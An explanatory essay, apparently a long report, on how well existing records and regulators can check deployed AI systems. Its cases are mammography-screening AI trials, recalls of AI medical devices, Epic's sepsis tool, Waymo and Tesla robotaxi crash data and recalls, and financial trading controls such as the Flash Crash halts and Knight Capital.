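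Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, and about two thirds of the increase came from finding extra cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. With AI, it was 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

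AI support increased the number of cancers found by 1.4 per 1,000 women, but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have gone undetected until a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives a more optimistic interpretation, noting that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was beneficial.

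MASAI is good evidence that this software, used in this way, did not make Swedish screening noticeably less safe. The trial used version 1.7, however, and the maker has since released version 2.1. A new trial of each version would take years. The Norwegian records allow a much faster comparison, but they cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new version.

### PRAIM and the radiologists' choices

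The German PRAIM study is larger but harder to interpret. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared 260,739 women who had at least one radiologist read their mammograms with AI to 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use it. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

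The software tagged mammograms that it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, the software showed a warning and prompted the radiologist to look again. Both radiologists still read every mammogram, and the consensus conference still decided whether to call a woman back, so PRAIM added AI to the existing checks without removing any.

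Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for mammograms the AI had tagged as normal and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function they wanted. This left a larger share of the suspicious cases in the group without AI, so Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their planned analysis.

Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists had read each mammogram and whether the software had tagged it as normal. Before the adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. After it, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7. The number of women called back was higher with AI before the adjustment (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4) but slightly lower after it (37.4, against 38.3). Reassuringly, when they tested their method on a made-up intervention that should have had no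 effect, it found almost none. Still, random assignment would have avoided the need for this adjustment.

The warnings offer more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and so found 204 cancers. Radiologists also corrected the software, finding 20 cancers on mammograms it had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues calculate that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7% and detection would still have been higher than without AI. However, the 20 cancers are only the ones that radiologists noticed. Until researchers have followed the women for two to three years, nobody will know how many others the software and both radiologists missed, or how many of the warnings that radiologists rejected were correct.

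Other trials used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI replaced one of two radiologists, and detection was no worse. In AI-STREAM, a South Korean trial, radiologists who worked alone used AI, much as those in the American clinics had used ImageChecker. They found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with it and 5.01 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combines the results of these two trials and MASAI but advises against using the average, because the trials tested different ways of working. A clinic that wants to know whether AI is safe needs a trial that kept the same human checks the clinic would use.

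### Two studies of recalled devices

Few AI products get a trial like MASAI. Most AI medical devices in the US reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. MedTech Dive reports that clearance does not require clinical studies. If a cleared device turns out to be faulty, the maker may have to recall it, which can mean anything from correcting the software to taking the product off the market.

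If validation before use prevents failures, devices with clinical studies should have fewer recalls. Two papers tested this on largely the same devices, and their results seem to conflict.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Records up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Comparison | No reported validation | Information about a clinical study missing |
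| Result after adjustment | Odds ratio 2.8 (1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation as for devices with it. They adjusted for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for other devices. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that investors may push these companies to launch products too early.

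Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as a separate recall, which gave 182 recalls for the 60 recalled devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, though 96.6% of all the devices studied had no recall in their first year. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

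In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) estimated that makers recalled devices with missing information about a clinical study at 1.39 times the rate of devices with a study. The interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true rate could be somewhat lower than for devices with a study, or more than three times as high. Ren and colleagues still describe this as an association because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1, a less strict standard than most medical studies use.

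Before any adjustment, the two studies' results are very similar. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 13 of 505 devices with a clinical study (2.6%), 17 of 218 without one (7.8%) and 13 of 180 for which the information was missing (7.2%). The odds ratio for devices without a study, compared with those that had one, is about 3.2, close to Lee and colleagues' 2.8. Odds ratios and hazard ratios are also usually similar when so few devices are recalled, so most of the disagreement must come from the adjustments.

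Ren and colleagues considered more than 30 variables and used a statistical method that pulls weak effects towards zero, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. Only 43 devices had been recalled, so the method had little data. One variable was whether the product included hardware. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device, but only 2.1% of software-only products. If products with hardware also have fewer clinical studies, some of the apparent benefit of validation comes from the difference between hardware and software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a product included hardware.

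Ren and colleagues also adjusted for the kinds of problem that users and manufacturers had reported for each device, which may have hidden a real benefit of testing. If a poorly tested product misreads scans, hospitals may report the errors and the maker may then recall it. In that case the lack of testing caused the recall through the errors, so an analysis that compares only devices with the same reported errors will underestimate the effect of testing.

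Lee and colleagues' estimate may be too high because it leaves out hardware, and Ren and colleagues' may be too low because it adjusts for reported problems. In Ren and colleagues' model, the risk of recall within a year for a typical device with no reported problems is 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with wide margins of error. A modest benefit from validation seems likely, but neither study can establish it. Careful companies may both run more clinical studies and build better products, so the better products could explain why their devices are recalled less often.

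The label "clinical study" also covers work of very different quality. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of Ren and colleagues' device list, found that any details of the study design had been published for only 4 of the 13 recalled devices with a clinical study. Both a study like the early ones of ImageChecker and a trial like MASAI would count as validation here.

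Recalls are a poor measure of failure. A device may be recalled for a fault unrelated to its AI, such as an overheating part, and a company that looks harder for faults may recall more products. Neither study had data on how many patients were examined with each device, so neither could calculate failures per scan.

### A sepsis tool that passed its own tests

Software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how good test scores can mislead a hospital that has plenty of outcome records. Epic offered such a tool to hospitals that used its patient-record software, and hundreds adopted it. Epic reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score is the chance that the tool will rate a patient who develops sepsis as riskier than one who does not.

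In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis tool on 27,697 patients at their own hospital. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without, was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tool raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but still missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic has since overhauled the tool, so these figures apply to the old version.

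Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* explains part of the gap. One of the sepsis prediction tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors have already given antibiotics to 70 of them. A rule that flags everyone on antibiotics would seem to detect 70% of the cases, but it would tell doctors only what they already suspected. It would also miss the 30 untreated patients, for whom a warning would be most useful.

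Researchers call this leakage, because information about the outcome gets into the data used to predict it. Testing on more old records of the same kind would not have exposed the error, since they would all have contained the same clue. Somebody had to check what data the tool would have when a doctor needed the warning. Mammography software is less prone to this error when it uses only the images, which date from before the diagnosis. Its reference standard is also more reliable, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer, while no single test confirms sepsis.

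Michigan already had the patient records it needed to test the tool, and its researchers used them and published the result. Other hospitals had such records and much the same infrastructure, but those that switched the tool on without a local test got no protection from them. This fits what Cohen and Levinthal would expect, since the records were useful only to people who knew what to look for in them.

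### Follow-up after sale

Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of problems. Manufacturers must report certain faults, while doctors and others can choose to. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of these reports, as well as safety notices from 18 European countries, for all 903 devices. They found nothing on 826 of them, though the search matched the names of products and companies and may have missed some reports. Most of the 826 may work well, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe, since makers had recalled 22 of the 826, about half of all the recalled devices.

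Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device, such as uses its maker had not intended, were among those most strongly linked to recalls. Tests before sale are unlikely to catch many of these problems, because they depend on what staff do with the device day to day. Computer-aided detection also failed because of how staff used it.

About three quarters of the 903 devices are for radiology, but few are used on scans covered by anything like breast screening's system for finding missed cases. If software misses a small bleed on a brain scan, no national programme routinely checks the normal result against later diagnoses. The hospital may find out when the patient returns, or it may never hear of the case. The evidence from mammography therefore comes from the part of radiology with the best outcome records, and we can't assume that other scans get the same scrutiny.

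Researchers led by Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto searched trial registers and medical journals for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link only 2.5%, about 34 devices, to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness (HealthDay, 2026). Some hospitals probably also monitor their devices without publishing the results. Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, has suggested that the FDA could revoke a clearance after five years if the maker has published no clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice. Under such a rule, ImageChecker's maker would have had to produce that evidence by 2003, when radiologists were only beginning to use the software widely.

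## Driving: what crash monitoring can show, and what it misses

People usually learn of a car crash within seconds, while a missed cancer can go undiscovered for years. American police and insurers were recording crashes long before self-driving cars existed. If quick feedback and old records were enough, driverless taxis should be among the easiest AI systems to check.

### What roads had before automation

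Police officers file reports on the crashes they hear about, and each state keeps a database of these reports. Researchers can turn the counts into rates by dividing them by government estimates of how far people drive. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that Americans had 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

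The police never hear about roughly half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund (IIHS 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). Some drivers don't report crashes because they want to avoid higher premiums. Insurance claims fill part of this gap, because people who want money for a damaged car have a reason to report the crash.

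Cars have to meet federal standards, and manufacturers have to recall those with safety defects. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees both. Engineers can test a part such as a curtain airbag by measuring how fast it inflates at different temperatures in a laboratory and then crashing a car fitted with it. Kalra and Paddock point out that this works because such parts are fairly simple and engineers can recreate the conditions the parts will face, but nobody can recreate everything that might happen on a public road.

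States tested human drivers before licensing them. An applicant typically takes an eye test, a test on the rules of the road and a short drive with an examiner. The drive covers very few situations, but the examiner can assume that an adult who handles them also knows much that the test leaves out, such as that a child may follow a ball into the street. Software might pass the same drive without knowing such things, and the company could replace that software the following week. There were therefore tests for vehicles and for human drivers, but none for software that drives.

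### A reporting order written for automated cars

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their crashes. NHTSA imposed a similar requirement nationwide in 2021 through its Standing General Order. By then Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, had been carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver for about a year.

NHTSA wrote the order for automated driving, so it does not count as existing infrastructure in the sense used here. California's rule does not count either, for the same reason, even though it predates the first driverless taxi service. Researchers still use the older police records to get the human crash rate, which they compare with the new reports.

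That comparison is difficult because companies and ordinary drivers report different things. A human driver generally has to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. Until NHTSA amended the order in 2025, a company had to report it even when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The thresholds are now closer, but companies still report more fully than human drivers because they risk penalties if they don't. Their cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light knock can cost enough to count as a crash.

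Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Comparing the raw number of reports with police data would therefore greatly exaggerate how often robotaxis crash, because of detection bias.

### How many miles would be enough

Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record proved anything about deaths. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that no one dies during the test:

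*miles needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − death rate per mile)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is 0.0000000109 per mile. For 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is ln(0.05), about −3.0, and the bottom is almost exactly −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles.

Self-driving cars as deadly as human drivers would cause about three deaths in 275 million miles on average, but they would have a 5% chance of causing none by luck. If the cars drive that far without a death, we can therefore be fairly confident that their true death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

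If the fleet has one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise that to about 580 million. Even a fleet whose true death rate was only a fifth of the human rate would have a 45% chance of failing the original test by having at least one death in 275 million miles.

Stricter questions need far more driving, while commoner kinds of failure need far less, as Kalra and Paddock's results show:

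| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur (95% confidence) | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate (80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that the human fatality rate is fixed and known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A driverless car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade might therefore be less safe than human drivers in the next.

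When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars were safe by test-driving them before release, and recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules designed to change as evidence came in. In practice, most of the evidence has come from passenger services already on the road.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

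In September 2026 Waymo published safety data covering 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. Nearly two thirds of those miles were in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rest were in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The total does not show that Waymo's cars match human drivers' death rate, even though it is very close to 275 million miles.

The 275 million figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths but includes them in "serious injury or worse". It acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough in the areas where it operates to make a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths alone.

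The calculation also assumes that the same software drives every mile, but Waymo keeps changing its software. An older edition of Waymo's data gives a total of 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need more than 16 months to reach 275 million. To keep the software unchanged for that long, Waymo would have to leave known faults uncorrected, which could endanger the public.

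Waymo combines crash data from all versions of its system, arguing that smaller groups would contain too few crashes and that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. The combined figure is good evidence of how the fleet has performed so far, but weaker evidence about the newest version. The main evidence for a new version is Waymo's own safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system is safe enough to release.

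The human death rate also covers motorcycles, lorries, motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets and leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven little. Waymo's cities get hardly any snow. The right human rate for the streets where Waymo drives could be higher or lower than 1.09, and it changes whenever Waymo enters a new city.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one engineer agrees with a colleague that it is normally wrong to assume nothing changes, but still defends the calculation. The engineer argues that if the evidence would be too weak even with everything held constant, a claim based on it must be overconfident. The engineer adds that developers already have other reasons to trust a car before it goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the miles driven add to those reasons.

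Waymo has driven more than enough miles to compare its injury crash rate with that of human drivers. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. That result is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers, and it excludes cases for which Waymo could not yet obtain a police report.

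Waymo raised the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also weighted the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because dense districts have more crashes. It could not adjust for the time of day with the public data.

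Insurance records, which existed before self-driving cars, offer another check. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88% lower. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 90% and 86%, so Waymo's newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study, but a large difference that appears in both insurance claims and crash reports would be harder to dismiss.

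Old crash records can also be used to test software, much as archived mammograms can. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This kind of test shows whether software avoids the mistakes people made, but it can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, because the records don't contain any.

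### The insurers' study

The best outside evidence comes from IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected the reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies filed under the federal order from 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, then excluded cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash happened. This second step removed about a quarter of the reported crashes and left 736.

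The researchers next read the crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted any crash in which an airbag went off, because that implies a fairly hard impact and an expensive repair. They did not count a crash if someone complained of pain but then left the scene. Only 22% of the 736 crashes met this standard. Of these, 89 involved Waymo, 50 Cruise, 10 Zoox and 10 other companies.

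Of Waymo's 89 crashes, 25 happened with a human supervising the car. The other 64 happened in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, a rate of roughly 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same areas and years. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 driverless crashes.

The judgement about what a reasonable person would report matters a great deal, because it removed more than three quarters of the crashes. But the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly left out about 136 driverless Waymo crashes. The comparison probably also favours humans in one respect, because many people fail to report crashes that they should, so police data understate the human rate.

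Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 85% fewer crashes involving no other vehicle. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The second reduction is probably smaller because a car can do less to avoid being hit from behind.

The 81% for injury crashes is almost the same as Waymo's own 82%. The results for individual cities agree less well, although they measure different things:

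| City | IIHS: crashes a person would report to police, 2021–2024 | Waymo: crashes with any injury, up to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so the IIHS result there rests on few crashes and could easily be due to chance. The difference in San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo may be better at avoiding injuries there than at avoiding minor damage. It also weights the human rate towards busy districts, which could account for some of the difference. A city official's idea of how much safer the cars are would depend heavily on which of the two San Francisco figures they saw.

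Researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The federal order requires companies to report crashes, but not how many miles they drive or whether a person was supervising. Without equivalent figures from Cruise, researchers could not tell whether 50 crashes was a high number for the distance its cars drove.

NHTSA designed the order mainly to find defects and enforce recalls, and a list of crashes is more useful for that than a crash rate. The order's data are now also the only national source for safety research. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

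### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxi service shows how little can be learned from crash reports without matching mileage. The service started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic Laws* (2025). Crashes from that period are evidence about the software and the observer together, not the software alone.

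In July 2026, Tesla announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if "notable" meant any crash that a person would report to the police, this would be weak evidence. The IIHS results imply that human drivers in its four cities have about four such crashes per million miles, or about 1.5 in 380,000. An average human driver would have a better than one in five chance of driving that far without one. Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths requires more than 700 times that distance.

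More recent reports are less favourable. Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service. Motorhead (2026), a critical blogger, uses the federal reports to argue in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's robotaxi crashes are rising faster than the miles its robotaxis drive.

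Eight crashes would be far more alarming over 100,000 miles than over several million, and their severity matters too. Remote operators also make the count harder to interpret. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes four more crash reports that Tesla had filed by July, one of which Tesla classed as a collision involving a remote operator. The public evidence is not enough to show whether Tesla's robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

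### The school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began repeatedly driving past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms extended. American drivers must stop for these buses because children may be crossing the road. A car that illegally drives past usually hits nobody, so the offence does not appear in crash rates.

Waymo explained the cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that change, the software wrongly classified some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus as blocking it, so they drove on.

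Waymo's own monitoring identified the first known case, on 22 September. An Atlanta television station also broadcast a video that month of a Waymo going around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

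Schools then supplied much of the evidence. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, as Claims Journal reported in *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one, the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

School buses can carry cameras that photograph any vehicle passing an extended stop arm, whether a person or software is driving. This makes the cameras closer to existing infrastructure than the federal order is. They could also reveal a dangerous habit before it hurt anyone, whereas an order about crashes would reveal it only after a car had hit something.

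The first correction was quick by the standards of most industries. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. It owns all the cars and can update them remotely, so it did not have to ask owners to bring them to a garage. The police had issued 12 citations by then, and Waymo said no collisions had resulted.

Waymo filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, more than three weeks after completing the repair. The form's spaces for naming any federal vehicle standard that the product breached are blank. The recall put the defect on the public record, but it did not cause the repair or test whether the repair worked. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to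 fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo with nobody inside passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

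This time the software had correctly stopped the car and requested help, but the human check failed. A fix that only made the car wait for buses would not have prevented this. Five human drivers also passed the same bus, which suggests that human drivers do this often. That does not excuse Waymo, but the rate at which human drivers do it is worth knowing, and Waymo considered that rate when it decided on the recall.

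In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether an earlier remedy was adequate. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete.

That finding shows the fix did not end the problem, but the fix may still have reduced it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the repair, and the period afterwards was much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 12 incidents in the two months before the repair and 18 in the six months after it. Most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly number had fallen from six to three. Waymo was also driving many more miles by 2026.

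Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's public filing hides the total, so outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but police do not cite every violation, and few school buses run during the summer holidays.

The delay in questioning the repair is the most worrying part for the correction premise. Waymo wrote, validated and installed the fix in weeks, but NHTSA didn't open its query into whether the fix had worked until almost a year later. The schools' records had suggested much earlier that the problem was continuing. Austin's count had reached 20 by 6 January, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). The case with the remote assistant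 followed within a week.

Waymo acted more cautiously with a later fault. In November 2026 it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes, which happened 11 times in total, as Hale (2026) reported in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo kept the cars off freeways while it had no final fix. A restriction like this protects people while engineers look for the cause, and it does not depend on the first repair being right.

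### When the operator withholds information

The federal order can work quickly when a robotaxi hits someone and the company cooperates. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, and the agency opened an investigation. But the order relies on the company to describe the crash fully, and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, did not do so in October 2023.

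On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

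A crash database could have recorded the Cruise crash as a single collision started by a human driver, leaving out the robotaxi's worst mistake. Better statistics would not have revealed that mistake, because the evidence of it was in the video. California found out because two agencies had separate access to information about the crash, and it could act at once because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. The Austin school district also had good evidence about Waymo, but it could only ask the company to stop.

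## Finance: whether controls built for older models hold for new ones

Austin's schools had no power to force a stop, but American stock exchanges can halt trading in a share within seconds, and no broker can refuse. Finance had all five parts of verification infrastructure long before generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Banks checked their models against actual results, exchanges kept records of orders, and regulators could fine a firm or shut it down. In April 2026, though, US bank regulators left generative AI and AI agents out of their guidance on banks' models. The durability premise depends heavily on whether the old checks fail on these systems or the regulators just put off a decision.

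### What banks and markets could already check

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and how much their investments could lose. Before a large bank relies on a model, independent validators (staff who did not build it) question its assumptions and data, test it on new cases, and can ask for changes.

Backtesting compares a model's forecasts with what happened. Suppose a bank's model estimates each evening that there is a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million the next day. If the estimate is right, losses should pass $10 million on two or three days out of 250 trading days, which is about a year. Rules adopted in 1996 by the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, allow up to four such days. Five to nine raise doubts about the model and can force the bank to hold more capital. With ten or more, supervisors presume that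 the model is wrong.

A year of backtesting leaves some doubt about whether a model is correct, even with a new result every day. A correct model has an 11% chance of five or more bad days in that year, while a model whose bad days come three times as often as forecast still has a 13% chance of four or fewer.

Markets have controls on what a firm does as well as on what it predicts. A pre-trade limit rejects an order before it reaches the exchange if the order is too large or would take the firm past its credit limit. An audit trail records who placed, changed or cancelled each order, and when. A trading halt stops everyone from trading when a price moves too far.

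How soon a firm learns of a mistake depends heavily on the business:

| Activity | When an error usually comes to light | What the records leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Trading | Seconds or minutes for a faulty order | What prices would have done without the firm's own trades |
| Card fraud | Days or weeks, when a cardholder notices a strange payment | Whether the payments that the bank blocked were really fraudulent |
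| Lending | Often years, when a borrower stops paying | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid |

Lenders also can't judge how a model will perform in a recession just by making many loans. A bank that made 10,000 mortgages in 2005 had plenty of results by 2009, but all its borrowers had lived through the same housing boom and crash, so those results are closer to one observation of a recession than to 10,000.

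Trading has by far the shortest feedback delay of the three, but it still had two serious accidents, in 2010 and 2012.

### The Flash Crash and the trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to almost 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close, with much of the fall taking only minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. According to the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the fall began when traders were already nervous and a fund company set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

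The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The fund's program was working as designed, so a check that it followed its instructions would have found nothing wrong.

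Exchanges had been able to halt the whole market since 1988, following the 1987 crash, but the halt required the Dow to fall by 10% and was not triggered. Instead, the futures exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to rise soon afterwards. The pause may not fully explain the recovery, but it gave buyers a moment to return.

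Trading in individual shares had no such pause. Investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Within five weeks, the SEC approved a five-minute pause in trading for any large company's stock that moved 10% in five minutes. From 2013, exchanges replaced this pause with price bands that follow each stock's recent price, and trading pauses if the price stays at the edge of its band. They also lowered the first threshold for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which the index reached on four days in March 2020.

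These halts depend only on prices, so they work the same way whether a person, an old program or a new AI agent placed the orders. They can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, and traders struggled to price funds when some of the shares in them were not trading.

Fixing the trading records took longer than fixing the trading halts. The regulators needed almost five months to publish a full reconstruction of the crash, partly because no single audit trail covered every market. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build one, but brokers didn't start reporting share trades to it until 2020.

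### Knight Capital

The SEC also adopted a market-access rule in November 2010, requiring any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that automatically rejected orders that exceeded its credit or capital limits or looked like mistakes. The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

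The SEC later set out the causes in an enforcement order. Knight had been installing new code on eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a trading function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight's programmers had moved the code that signalled to this function when an order was complete, and they had not retested the function afterwards.

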